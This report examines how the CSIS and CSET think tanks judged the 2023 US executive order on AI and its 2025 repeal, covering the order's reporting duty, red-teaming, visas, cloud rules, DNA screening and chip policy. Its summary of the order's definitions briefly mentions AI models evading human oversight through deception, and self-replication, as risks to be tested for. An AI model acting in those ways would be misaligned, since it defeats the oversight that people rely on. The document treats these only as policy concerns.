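# CSIS and CSET on the 2023 US executive order on AI and its repeal in 2025

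## What did the 2023 order require, and who are CSIS and CSET?

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his main directive on artificial intelligence. It assigned federal agencies work on subjects ranging from biological weapons to tenant screening. A short part of the order required private companies developing the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the finished models, and what their safety tests had found. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a later White House order required officials to review everything agencies had done under it.

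The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research centers in Washington, wrote about the order and its repeal. Both advise policymakers on technology and national security. Without knowing exactly what duties the order placed on AI developers, it is hard to judge whether the centers defended those duties or mainly the parts of the order that served American competitiveness and security. Even people close to the order described the duties loosely.

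### Which models the order covered

The order created a legal category, the dual-use foundation model. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people adapt to many tasks. The definition sits in section 3(k), which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces in full. (AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies that a CSET project maintains.) A model fell within the definition if it met these conditions:

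- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data, without examples that people have labeled;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- it applies across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

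Section 3(k) gives three examples of such dangers. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. This third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct it. The drafters gave it the same status as weapons and hacking. They introduced the examples with "such as", so a model could also qualify on other grounds.

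Safeguards did not affect whether a model counted under the order. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about pathogens would still count if the underlying model had the dangerous ability.

### What developers had to report

The reporting duty is in section 4.2(a), on page 75197 of the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent" to do so. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to collect the reports.

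A company had to describe its current and planned training activities and the physical and cyber protections around the training process. It had to state who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. Weights are the model's finished parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests and the steps it had taken to meet safety objectives, such as fixes that improved those results.

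The order separately required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not they trained any models.

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters these duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. The Secretary first had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the following figures applied. The operations in them are single steps of computer arithmetic, on whole numbers or on numbers with a decimal point.

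| What had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data center, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

The definition in 3(k) concerns what a model can do, while the thresholds count arithmetic operations, and the order does not explain how the two relate. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted this gap in a client alert, *The AI Executive Order*, and suggested that any model above a threshold was necessarily a dual-use foundation model. That reading works tolerably for the 10^26 threshold but badly for the biological one, since a model trained mainly on gene or protein sequences has hardly been trained on "broad data" and may be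 of little use outside biology.

The same alert quotes a White House spokesperson telling *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US." The text is much narrower, and under the interim rules developers did not have to report to the government on commercial models below the thresholds.

The order did not create a licensing requirement, and nothing in section 4.2 required a company to get permission for anything. Under the order, a developer could report a planned training run and begin it the next morning, or report alarming test results and release the model anyway. The order came closest to controlling release in section 4.4, which told the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president recommendations on regulating or overseeing models that might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, including their training,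 deployment and publication. Section 4.6 ordered a public consultation and a report on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Red-team tests and NIST's guidelines

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or behave harmfully to find its flaws. Section 3(d) of the order defines it broadly, to include testing for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations and the risk of misuse. Under that definition, testers often work with the developer in a controlled environment.

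Section 4.1(a)(ii) required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement and technical standards, to write guidelines within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The guidelines had to set out procedures that would enable developers, especially developers of dual-use foundation models, to run red-team tests, and had to include guidance on assessing and managing the safety of those models. AI inside national security systems was exempt. NIST also had to help make test environments available, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Separately, the Department of Energy had to build its own tools for checking whether models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats.

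The reporting requirement was due six months before NIST's guidelines. In the interim, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on four dangers: making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them; using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication or propagation. Compared with the examples in section 3(k), this list omits deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds self-replication.

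The interim wording covers only tests "that the company has conducted", so on a literal reading, a company that had run no tests had no results to send. The permanent wording refers to a model's performance in "relevant" testing based on NIST's guidance, but it doesn't make clear whether the testing itself was compulsory.

### How small a share this was

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The reporting duty and its thresholds take up less than one page, and the frontier-safety provisions, which also include the red-teaming task and two definitions, take up less than two in total.

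| Part of the order | Main contents | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Safety guidelines, including red-teaming; government testing tools | 1 |
| 4.2(a)–(b) | Reporting duty and thresholds | Under 1 |
| 4.2(c)–(e) | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | 2 |
| 4.3–4.8 | Infrastructure, cyber defense, weapons and biosecurity, synthetic content, open weights, federal data, a national security memorandum | 5 |
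| 5 | Immigration, research, patents and copyright, competition | 5 |
| 6–7 | Workers; civil rights | 4 |
| 8–9 | Health care, transport, education; privacy | 4 |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI, and hiring | 5 |
| 11 | International engagement | 1 |

The opening sections and the closing administrative sections fill the other pages. Section 4, on safety and security, is the longest in the order, according to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a section-by-section summary by Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) for the legal publication *Lawfare*. The frontier-safety provisions are a minor part of that section.

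Several other parts of the order cover subjects that CSIS and CSET work on. On immigration, the order required the State and Homeland Security departments to speed up visas for AI experts and review the routes by which they can stay. On research capacity, it started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, and set a goal of training 500 new scientists by 2025. On cyber defense, the Pentagon and Homeland Security each had to try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. On biosecurity, the White House science office had to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar material, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make its use a condition of their grants.

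The order's cloud provisions, which are separate from the reporting duty for American developers, directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The interim test for such a model also used 10^26 operations, combined with a condition about the computing cluster. "The order's compute threshold" can therefore mean the rule about American developers or the one about foreign customers, and someone who supports one may not support the other.

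Page counts are a crude measure. In most of those 36 pages, the order directed officials to write reports, convene councils or consider rules. Morrison Foerster noted that the order was unusual in also placing obligations directly on private actors. Those obligations were in the short passage on models and clusters.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

A president can use an executive order to direct the executive branch, but not to make new law. Morrison Foerster, citing the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes that an order has the force of law only when it rests on power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Three CSIS scholars made the same point in *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the week the 2023 order was signed.

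Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer industry for national defense. Congress has defined national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster considered it an open question whether reports on commercial AI models fit that definition. The cloud provisions relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015, so a court could have struck down one set of duties without the other.

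The order had other limits. Its definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, so it only "encouraged" bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to consider acting. Section 13 made everything subject to existing law and to whatever money Congress provided, and gave nobody a right to sue the government over the order. Because the order was not a statute, the next president could also cancel it without Congress.

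### CSIS

Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. CSIS calls itself bipartisan, employs more than 275 full-time staff and says its purpose is to define the future of national security. The top bracket of its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* donor list, for gifts of $250,000 and up, consists of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The same bracket of its *Foundation and Nonprofit* list includes the Ford, Hewlett, Smith Richardson and Wadhwani foundations. Its corporate donors include Meta, NVIDIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

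CSIS spreads its work on AI over several programs. In April 2022 CSIS (2022) brought in Gregory Allen, a former strategy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to run an AI Governance Project within its Strategic Technologies Program. A year later Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to a new center for AI and advanced technologies, and CSIS (2023) named Allen as its director. Aalok Mehta later succeeded him. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists the center's priorities as national security, geopolitics, economic competitiveness and global governance. The commentary on the order drew on three programs. James Lewis directed the Strategic Technologies Program, Emily Benson led a project on trade and technology, and Michael Frank worked at the Wadhwani center.

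### CSET

CSET is much younger, dating from 2019. It is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and offers policymakers "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies." Its dominant funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has also paid for a good deal of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy raised its grant by $42 million, which by CSET's account brought total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. At the time the center had more than 50 full-time staff. Smaller donors include the Hewlett Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft and a safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers.

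CSET's declared interests extend beyond the order's frontier-safety provisions, which one might expect it to advocate given its main funder. In CSET's annual report for 2023, its executive director, Dewey Murdick, listed work on immigration, export controls, outbound investment and AI harms, and warned of policy discussion drifting toward "groupthink" on compute and AI governance. CSET's *Funding Policy* also contains the sentence "We do not advocate for policies", though it allows researchers to give their own assessment of actions that would promote security. An institutional campaign to save the reporting duty would have gone against that policy, so the lack of one is poor evidence that CSET's researchers thought the duty worthless.

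### Describing, criticizing and defending

CSIS has no such rule on the pages where it introduces itself, and it offers recommendations. But Lewis, Benson and Frank wrote its commentary on the order, and it is safest to read the views in it as theirs. The same is true of most of what either center published. CSIS now lists Lewis and Benson as non-resident and Frank as a former fellow, so a difference in tone between a CSIS piece from 2023 and one from 2025 may come from a change of writers rather than from anyone changing their mind.

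The pieces also differ in how they treat the order. Describing a provision means stating what it required, as Dougall and Ostrowski do throughout their summary. Criticizing it means finding fault with it, though a critic who thinks a threshold is badly set may still want the duty it triggers. Defending a provision means arguing for having it, keeping it or bringing it back. Advice on how to carry it out doesn't count as a defense, because people often advise on rules they would not have written.

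Lewis, Benson and Frank quote the order as requiring companies to share the results of "all red-team safety tests", but that phrase comes from the White House fact sheet released with the order. The order's own wording is more qualified. Assessments of this requirement in early commentaries may therefore be based on the fact sheet rather than the legal text.

Not arguing for the provisions is better evidence of indifference after the order's repeal on 20 January 2025 than before it. In 2023 the provisions were in force, so an analyst could explain them at length and have no reason to argue for keeping them. After the repeal, anyone who wanted them back had a reason to say so, though silence is still weak evidence about any one author.

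## What did the centers praise and fault in the order as a whole?

Researchers at both centers welcomed Executive Order 14110 but doubted that the government could carry it out. Their first complaints were mostly about Congress's unwillingness to legislate and agencies' shortages of staff and money, rather than the order's text. Much of their later, more detailed work covered visas, cloud computing, orders for synthetic DNA and, at CSIS, chips and electricity.

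### The first verdict from CSIS

In a CSIS commentary written just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Lewis, Benson and Frank found little in the order that was new in principle, because so many governments and international bodies had already issued guidelines on AI. Most such guidelines, they wrote, balance the risks of AI against the risk of losing its benefits. They judged the American rules "consequential, if not always groundbreaking", because the United States leads in developing the technology. They also called the order "levelheaded", partly because it avoids the phrase "existential risk".

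The centers mainly praised practical measures. They noted that using AI to repair software supported the government's existing cybersecurity strategy. They singled out the standards for biological synthesis as an important new requirement, but regretted that the standards applied only to federally funded projects. Many experts saw this area as the most likely near-term risk from AI. The centers gave the reporting duty and red-teaming one paragraph, where they also complained of "mission creep" in the administration's economic security policy.

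They were harder on the order's social and economic parts. They wrote that the United States had promoted privacy-protecting technology since the Obama administration "with little success", and that few users had taken up watermarks and other ways of detecting fakes. They wrote that the order raises discrimination and AI's effects on workers but "does not really address them", since it mostly asks for studies and principles. They dismissed the passages on small business and the Federal Trade Commission as "pet themes" with no specific action attached. They called the order "a kind of workplan as much as a rule" because they thought officials would have to develop most of it further.

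Still, they saw Congress as "the biggest obstacle to progress in making AI safer." They thought the powers Congress had already granted the president were inadequate, particularly on privacy, where California's law had filled part of the gap. They considered new federal legislation unlikely. Meanwhile, the administration was writing plans for "understaffed U.S. agencies to implement."

This is a complaint about Congress, and it suggests that the three wanted something firmer than an executive order, though they were vague about what. Privacy was the only subject where they plainly said a statute was missing. They did not ask Congress to write the reporting duty or the red-teaming provisions into law.

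On enforcement, Lewis, Benson and Frank observed that the order built on voluntary promises from large companies and argued that the government would still need those companies' cooperation. Industry was split over the order. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward", while NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, called it a "red tape wishlist". Lewis, Benson and Frank also wanted the administration to harmonize its guidelines with those of other countries, which they thought might be among its most important tasks. They did not discuss penalties and relied instead on "durable buy-in" from companies and foreign partners, which is an odd way to enforce duties that the order made compulsory.

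### First reactions at CSET

In November 2023 Tessa Baker summarized section 4 of the order, on safety and security, in a CSET blog post. She ended with a list of colleagues' reactions, which she said did not necessarily represent the center's view.

The first was that the deadlines were "really aggressive". More than 100 provisions in the order had deadlines, most within about a year. Baker took this as a sign that the White House wanted to act without waiting for Congress, which she thought was an important step. But she doubted that agencies could keep up without extra money, and wrote that "if any of it gets done, it will be an accomplishment".

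She worried most about NIST, which she called "small and mighty" and thought would probably need more people and funding. At least six provisions named the agency, and she expected officials to rely on it for many more. One of the frontier-safety provisions also depended on NIST, which had to write the red-teaming guidelines. CSET staff knew the agency's work well. They had commented on an early version of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the harms of AI, and built tools to help developers use it.

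Baker's colleagues also thought attention had narrowed too far. They considered the focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity vital, but wanted the government to collect information on the widest possible range of harms. Recent debate had centered on chatbots helping terrorists build biological weapons, and she wrote that the risks were much more diverse than "threats that might go boom." She also objected that a compute threshold measures how advanced a model is, not how risky it is.

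Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, agreed with the CSIS writers about Congress. She had attended a White House briefing at which a senior official said Biden had told his team to find every lever and pull them all. Toner told the journalist Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that the order was "really putting the ball in Congress's court" and that some problems, including the use of AI in policing and criminal justice, were largely outside the executive's reach.

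Toner went a little further than Lewis, Benson and Frank. She said Congress should strengthen measures that the White House could produce only in a tentative first version. She did not list them, but the reporting duty was probably among them, because she had just discussed the uncertainty over what would happen after a company reported a dangerous model. If so, no one else at either center came as close in those first days to asking for a law to back the frontier-safety provisions.

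The CSET newsletter of 16 November 2023 contains much less opinion. Its editors called the order "ambitious and expansive" and summarized it in six points. The reporting duty came first, followed by safety standards, immigration, shared research computing, and the government's own use of AI and hiring. The last point covered discrimination, fraud and job losses together. Putting the reporting duty first shows that the editors thought it was news, but they did not argue for or against it. They noted that Congress would have to fund the full research computing resource, for which a task force had recommended $2.6 billion.

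Two op-eds by CSET staff from the same weeks appear in the center's lists of work related to the order, though neither contains much assessment of it. In TIME, Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick proposed that the government borrow an approach from the military, which regulates dangerous equipment and also trains and qualifies the people who handle it. People who wanted to use the riskiest AI systems would have to pass vetting and training, and some, such as designers of biological agents, might carry an identifying number like a driver's license. Organizations could need qualifications too. Probasco and Murdick admitted that such a scheme would add bureaucracy, exclude some people and perhaps only inconvenience determined criminals, but they considered rules on engineering alone "never sufficient".

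According to CSET's notice of the op-ed, *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), Probasco and Murdick wanted regulation to extend beyond major companies and government users. The order's reporting duty fell on a handful of major developers, so the proposal would have added a different kind of rule. They did not suggest that it replace rules on developers.

Owen Daniels wrote about the order itself in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 December 2023. He stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). CSET had already published a report in October 2023 on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible, and on the tension between being open for that purpose and protecting privacy and security.

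### The tracker and the report card

CSET's most sustained work on the order as a whole was a tracker of its tasks. Kinoshita, Koslosky and Baker (2024), in *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, listed each task with the agency responsible and the deadline. They had put the tracker online by mid-November 2023 and last updated its data on 3 May 2024. It also covered requests for public comment, of which the order required at least four.

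CSET called the order "a significant step in AI policy" when it introduced the tracker, but the tracker itself is neutral. It covers key provisions with deadlines, so it lists the reporting duty as a task for the Commerce Department. A reader could use it to see when the department had to act, but not whether companies' reports were useful to officials.

On 31 January 2024 CSET held an online event called "AI Executive Order Report Card" and invited its audience to discuss what the government had achieved and what remained to be done. The panelists were Heather Frase, who worked on assessing AI systems, Jack Corrigan, who studied innovation and competitiveness, and Luke Koslosky, who studied the workforce. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported on the discussion.

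Koslosky reviewed 38 tasks and found that agencies had completed 11. Another 25 were in progress and not yet due, and he could not judge two immigration tasks without talking to embassies. He found none overdue. That was a better start than Baker had expected in November, but she had mentioned more than 100 provisions with deadlines, far more than the 38 he reviewed, and completing a task does not necessarily mean doing it well.

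Frase explained why the count might overstate what the order achieved. Many of its directives required officials to make plans or write guidance. Putting safety measures into practice was a further step, she said, and "the big thing that we require" for that was funding. She didn't blame the drafters, saying that the order "did what it can do" but would not solve the country's problems alone.

Corrigan picked out critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, as an exception. There, the order set a timetable for assessing the risks of AI, told agencies to work NIST's framework into their safety guidelines, and laid out a way to make those guidelines binding where necessary. Since about the early 1980s, he said, private companies had outspent the government on research and development by roughly four to one, and he thought the gap was larger in AI. He saw the order as a way to steer private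 work through competition policy, regulation and technical standards. He did not think the White House was trying to regain control of innovation, or that agencies should be driving it.

Koslosky himself criticized the order for calling on the government to hire more "AI talent" without defining the term well. Agencies kept different lists of the skills and jobs involved, and he thought the problem was worst for non-technical staff.

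The event took place three days after the Commerce Department's deadline for requiring developers to report, but *The Hoya*'s account doesn't mention any panelist discussing those reports. They may have come up anyway, since a short newspaper article leaves out most of a panel discussion, and CSET's announcement of the event had listed the testing of new AI systems among the order's subjects. The reporter wrote mostly about money, infrastructure and jobs.

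### Visas

The two centers agreed most closely on immigration. The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign specialist for a limited time, and Congress caps the number of new visas each year. Biden could tell officials to modernize the system but could not raise the cap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* sorts the order's visa measures into six groups, including new H-1B rules, easier visa renewal inside the country for some students and exchange visitors, and clearer guidance on visas for people of exceptional ability.

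Lewis, Benson and Frank called the plan to modernize visas "a welcome improvement" but "not a game changer" unless the government also raised the cap for highly skilled applicants. Seven weeks later Koslosky (2023), in *CSET Response to Docket DHS 2023 0005*, made the same case to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles visa petitions. He wrote that companies with active AI programs hired more than 34,000 H-1B workers from 2015 to 2018 and paid them no less than Americans. He inferred that the companies could not find domestic workers for these jobs. Yet the cap did not rise with the labor force or the economy, and strategically important industries had no exemption.

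He preferred to exempt AI researchers, entrepreneurs and graduates of top American AI programs from the caps on H-1B visas and green cards. Failing that, Congress could create new visa categories for emerging technologies, raise or remove the overall limits, or tie them to economic growth. He also asked the agency to weigh applicants' skills more heavily than the names of their degrees, because many AI specialists studied physics, linguistics or philosophy.

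Koslosky was commenting on a rule that the agency had proposed on 23 October 2023, a week before Biden signed the order, and he did not mention the order. CSET's tracker still lists his comment as the center's analysis of section 5.1, on attracting AI talent. The comment is good evidence of what CSET wanted on immigration, but not of what it thought of the order.

Despite its stated policy against advocacy, CSET here used its own name to encourage Congress to change the law, and listed measures that the Biden administration "should advocate for". The policy evidently allowed such recommendations, at least when an agency had asked for comments, so it is a weaker excuse for CSET's silence on the frontier-safety provisions than it first appears.

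### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order's cloud provisions would require American companies to run identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", on foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers. Baker wrote that the checks might be "a tough pill to swallow for firms", and that the provisions seemed more aggressive than many CSET researchers had expected, especially on resale abroad. She did not oppose the provisions, but said CSET would watch how the department defined and regulated them.

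In October 2023, BIS tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip might still rent time on one in a data center outside China, and BIS asked the public what to do about that. In its comment of 17 January 2024, CSET (2024) advised against new restrictions on American companies selling cloud computing to Chinese customers.

CSET argued that BIS had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese cloud companies running data centers abroad, by barring them from buying the chips. It found little public evidence that developers in China were training advanced models on foreign clouds. China's data laws discouraged the practice, and organizations doing military work were unlikely to trust a foreign provider with their data. CSET expected the problem to grow if the chips available outside China increased their lead over those available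 inside.

Against this small benefit the comment set three costs:

- Customers could go elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market, but rivals were growing, and the Indian company Yotta had ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and planned to order as many again.
- Chinese developers who lost access to foreign clouds would have more reason to use Chinese chips, which would help Chinese designers improve them.
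- American officials would lose a view of what Chinese developers were doing. CSET suggested that reports from cloud companies on Chinese use of controlled chips could give policymakers useful information.

CSET opposed the ban but offered two designs in case BIS went ahead with it. The agency could stop anyone in China from renting controlled chips, or stop named military and other restricted customers from renting any chips. Both designs would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers were, so CSET thought it would help to have better identity checks, the kind of measure that had surprised its researchers in the order.

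The second half of the comment is about monitoring large models that anyone, Chinese or not, trains on rented computers. CSET connected this aim with the 2023 order. A cloud company would have to notice that a customer was training a large model, work out whether the model had dangerous abilities, and decide whether to act. CSET accepted a compute threshold as an imperfect way to notice the training. Identifying dangerous abilities was harder, since a model might acquire them only late in development, and the government had no standard definition of a "capability of concern". BIS could avoid this difficulty by considering who the customer was, and treating a developer headquartered in China more warily than a British one.

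CSET suggested that BIS might begin by requiring only notifications, so that it could adjust the threshold and work out problems with the companies before asking for more. Later, BIS might require developers to meet testing standards, which nobody had yet written. CSET said it could not offer detailed recommendations on these questions. Its comment advised BIS on how to build a monitoring system but did not make a full case for having one. Although the comment was about export controls, which seem far from frontier safety, it led CSET to the same problems.

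### Cyber defense and DNA orders

CSET most warmly praised two provisions in its staff's areas of expertise. One was the cyber-defense pilot at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Baker wrote, "we are excited to see this," expected both departments to learn a lot, and pointed readers to four CSET reports on AI and cybersecurity published since June 2021.

The other concerned synthetic DNA. Researchers order custom strands by mail from companies that make them. Most orders are harmless, but some sequences code for toxins or make a pathogen more dangerous, and a skilled person can rebuild certain viruses entirely from their genetic code. Screening means checking the sequence, the customer or both before filling an order. The government had published screening advice in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most suppliers screened voluntarily. The executive order's condition on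 federal research grants was the first national screening requirement.

In CSET's biosecurity post, *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram wrote that they were "particularly excited" by the requirement, which experts had been recommending for nearly two decades. They wrote that it would cover most biological research, but its main gap was that a lone attacker without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that did not screen. They said closing that gap would take legislation to make screening universal.

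Batalis and Venkatram also asked how officials would keep lists of dangerous sequences up to date, and whether the rules would cover benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Such lists are incomplete, and a capable person can design around them. The order gave officials the same 180 days to write the framework and to consult industry about it, so the two wondered how the advice could arrive in time.

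CSET returned to the subject after the order's first deadlines had passed, in a webinar on 6 June 2024 titled *Assessing the AIxBio Policy Landscape*. Venkatram moderated a discussion between Batalis, science policy consultant Sarah Carter, and Matthew Walsh of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. By then the White House science office had published its screening framework, and Homeland Security had sent the president its report on AI and weapons of mass destruction. In a follow-up post, CSET described "great progress" and then set out what was still difficult.

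The panelists agreed that the danger of a sequence depends on what someone does with it, which makes it hard to decide what belongs on a list. Suppliers also have to judge whether a customer has a legitimate use for a suspicious order, and Carter said they had very few resources to guide them. All three wanted the studies of AI and biological risk commissioned by the executive order to compare what people could do with and without AI tools. Otherwise, researchers cannot distinguish the danger that AI adds from what a person could already do with a library and a search engine.

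CSET remained interested in screening after the order's repeal. In April 2025, less than three months later, Batalis and Venkatram published an op-ed on the difficulties of screening, according to CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025). The next month, another executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the office had done so, according to the website Legis1, which wrongly credits the May 2025 order to the Biden administration.

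### Chips and energy at CSIS

CSIS staff paid close attention to the security side of the administration's AI policy in its last months. In October 2024, Biden issued the national security memorandum on AI that section 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for (the Center for a New American Security reproduces the text with comments in CNAS 2024). CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* compares it with NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a huge American arms buildup against the Soviet Union. Officials had told CSIS that such early Cold War documents directly inspired the memorandum. The writers called the comparison imperfect because the memorandum did not propose such a buildup.

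In the week before Biden left office, Gregory Allen recorded two "emergency" podcasts in two days. The first, CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), covered a rule published on 13 January on exports of AI chips. The rule let the United States and 18 partners buy without limit and barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries could each buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, or twice that if they agreed to cut AI ties with China. Large American cloud companies could build beyond those limits if they met security standards and kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

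Allen considered the rule the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since its first chip controls in October 2022. He defended it against critics such as Senator Ted Cruz, who had said it would crush American leadership in semiconductors. Allen replied that a country that refused the American terms would end up with "no AI chips," because Huawei, China's best designer of AI chips, could not get enough of them made.

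In its cloud comment a year earlier, CSET had nearly the opposite worry, that restrictions would send customers to foreign suppliers and speed up Chinese chip design. The two positions don't directly conflict, since CSET was writing about renting computing power to Chinese customers and Allen about selling chips to the rest of the world. But they differ in emphasis on how soon American controls would lead to foreign competition.

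Allen's one condition was quick reform of energy permits. Without it, he said, the rule would be "a disaster", because it pushed companies to build data centers in America, where they could not get enough electricity. The next day Biden signed an order on that subject, which Allen discussed with Joseph Majkut, the director of CSIS's energy and climate program, in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The energy and defense departments would each choose at least three federal sites for very large data centers with new clean power. Using federal land would avoid state and local permits, and the order aimed to protect other customers from higher bills.

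Allen described the chip rule and the energy order as a "one-two punch". He and Majkut both expected President Trump to keep the basic approach and drop the preference for clean energy. Majkut saw a "near zero" chance that officials would be carrying out the order as written a year later.

Neither man mentioned Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked six days after the second episode. The omission alone means little, because each episode was about a document published that day. Allen's reasoning is more informative, because he told listeners that leading developers expected AI as capable as a person within a few years and treated this as a reason to keep chips from China and build data centers in the United States. He did not ask whether the government should know what tests those developers were running.

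### How the early work divides by subject

| Subject | Main documents | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order | CSIS commentary; CSET newsletter; Kinoshita and colleagues' tracker; report-card event in The Hoya | Welcome, but short of money and legislation |
| Section 4 | CSET post | Important, rushed and too narrow on risks |
| Visas | Koslosky; passage in the CSIS commentary | Helpful, but the cap must rise |
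| Cloud computing | CSET comment; passage in the section 4 post | Surprise at the order's checks; against a separate ban on Chinese customers |
| DNA screening | CSET post; CSET follow-up | Strong approval, with gaps to close |
| Chip exports | CSIS podcast | Largely favorable |
| Energy for AI | CSIS podcast | Useful tools that Trump would revise |

The chip rule and the energy order were separate policies from the 2023 order, so those two rows show what interested CSIS, not what it thought of the 2023 order. By May 2024, CSET's tracker page linked to five analyses of the order itself: the survey of section 4, the post on DNA screening, Koslosky's comment on visas, a comment to the White House budget office on how agencies should manage their own AI, and a comment to NIST. None focused on the reporting duty, although Baker's survey covered it.

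Three of the five were replies to requests from agencies, so the agencies had chosen the subjects. CSET's assessment and cybersecurity teams answered the request about the order's red-teaming task in a comment sent to NIST on 2 February 2024.

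## How did they judge the duty to report to the government?

On 26 January 2024, a week before CSET sent that comment, the Commerce Department put the order's reporting duty into effect. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Researchers at both centers had published their first judgments of the duty in the weeks after Biden signed the order, before anyone outside government could see how it would work.

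### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey that day at Stanford's Hoover Institution, an event covered in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). Companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over safety data "so we can review it," according to the news article *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Raimondo made the duty sound wider than it was, as had the White House spokesperson who spoke of all commercial models. The order's thresholds excluded nearly every model then in use. Three days later the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports.

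Almost nothing about the companies' reports to the government is public. The best evidence that companies filed any is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It states that developers "have notified" the department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The department did not name the companies, say how many reports it received, or describe any findings. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

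In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system. BIS (2024) called the January exercise a "pilot survey", and one of its officials said the new rule would help "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research." The text is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked like this:

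1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS a list of any training runs above 10^26 operations, or large clusters, that it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and on anything else that bore on safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven.
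4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that for seven quarters in a row, and could then stop.

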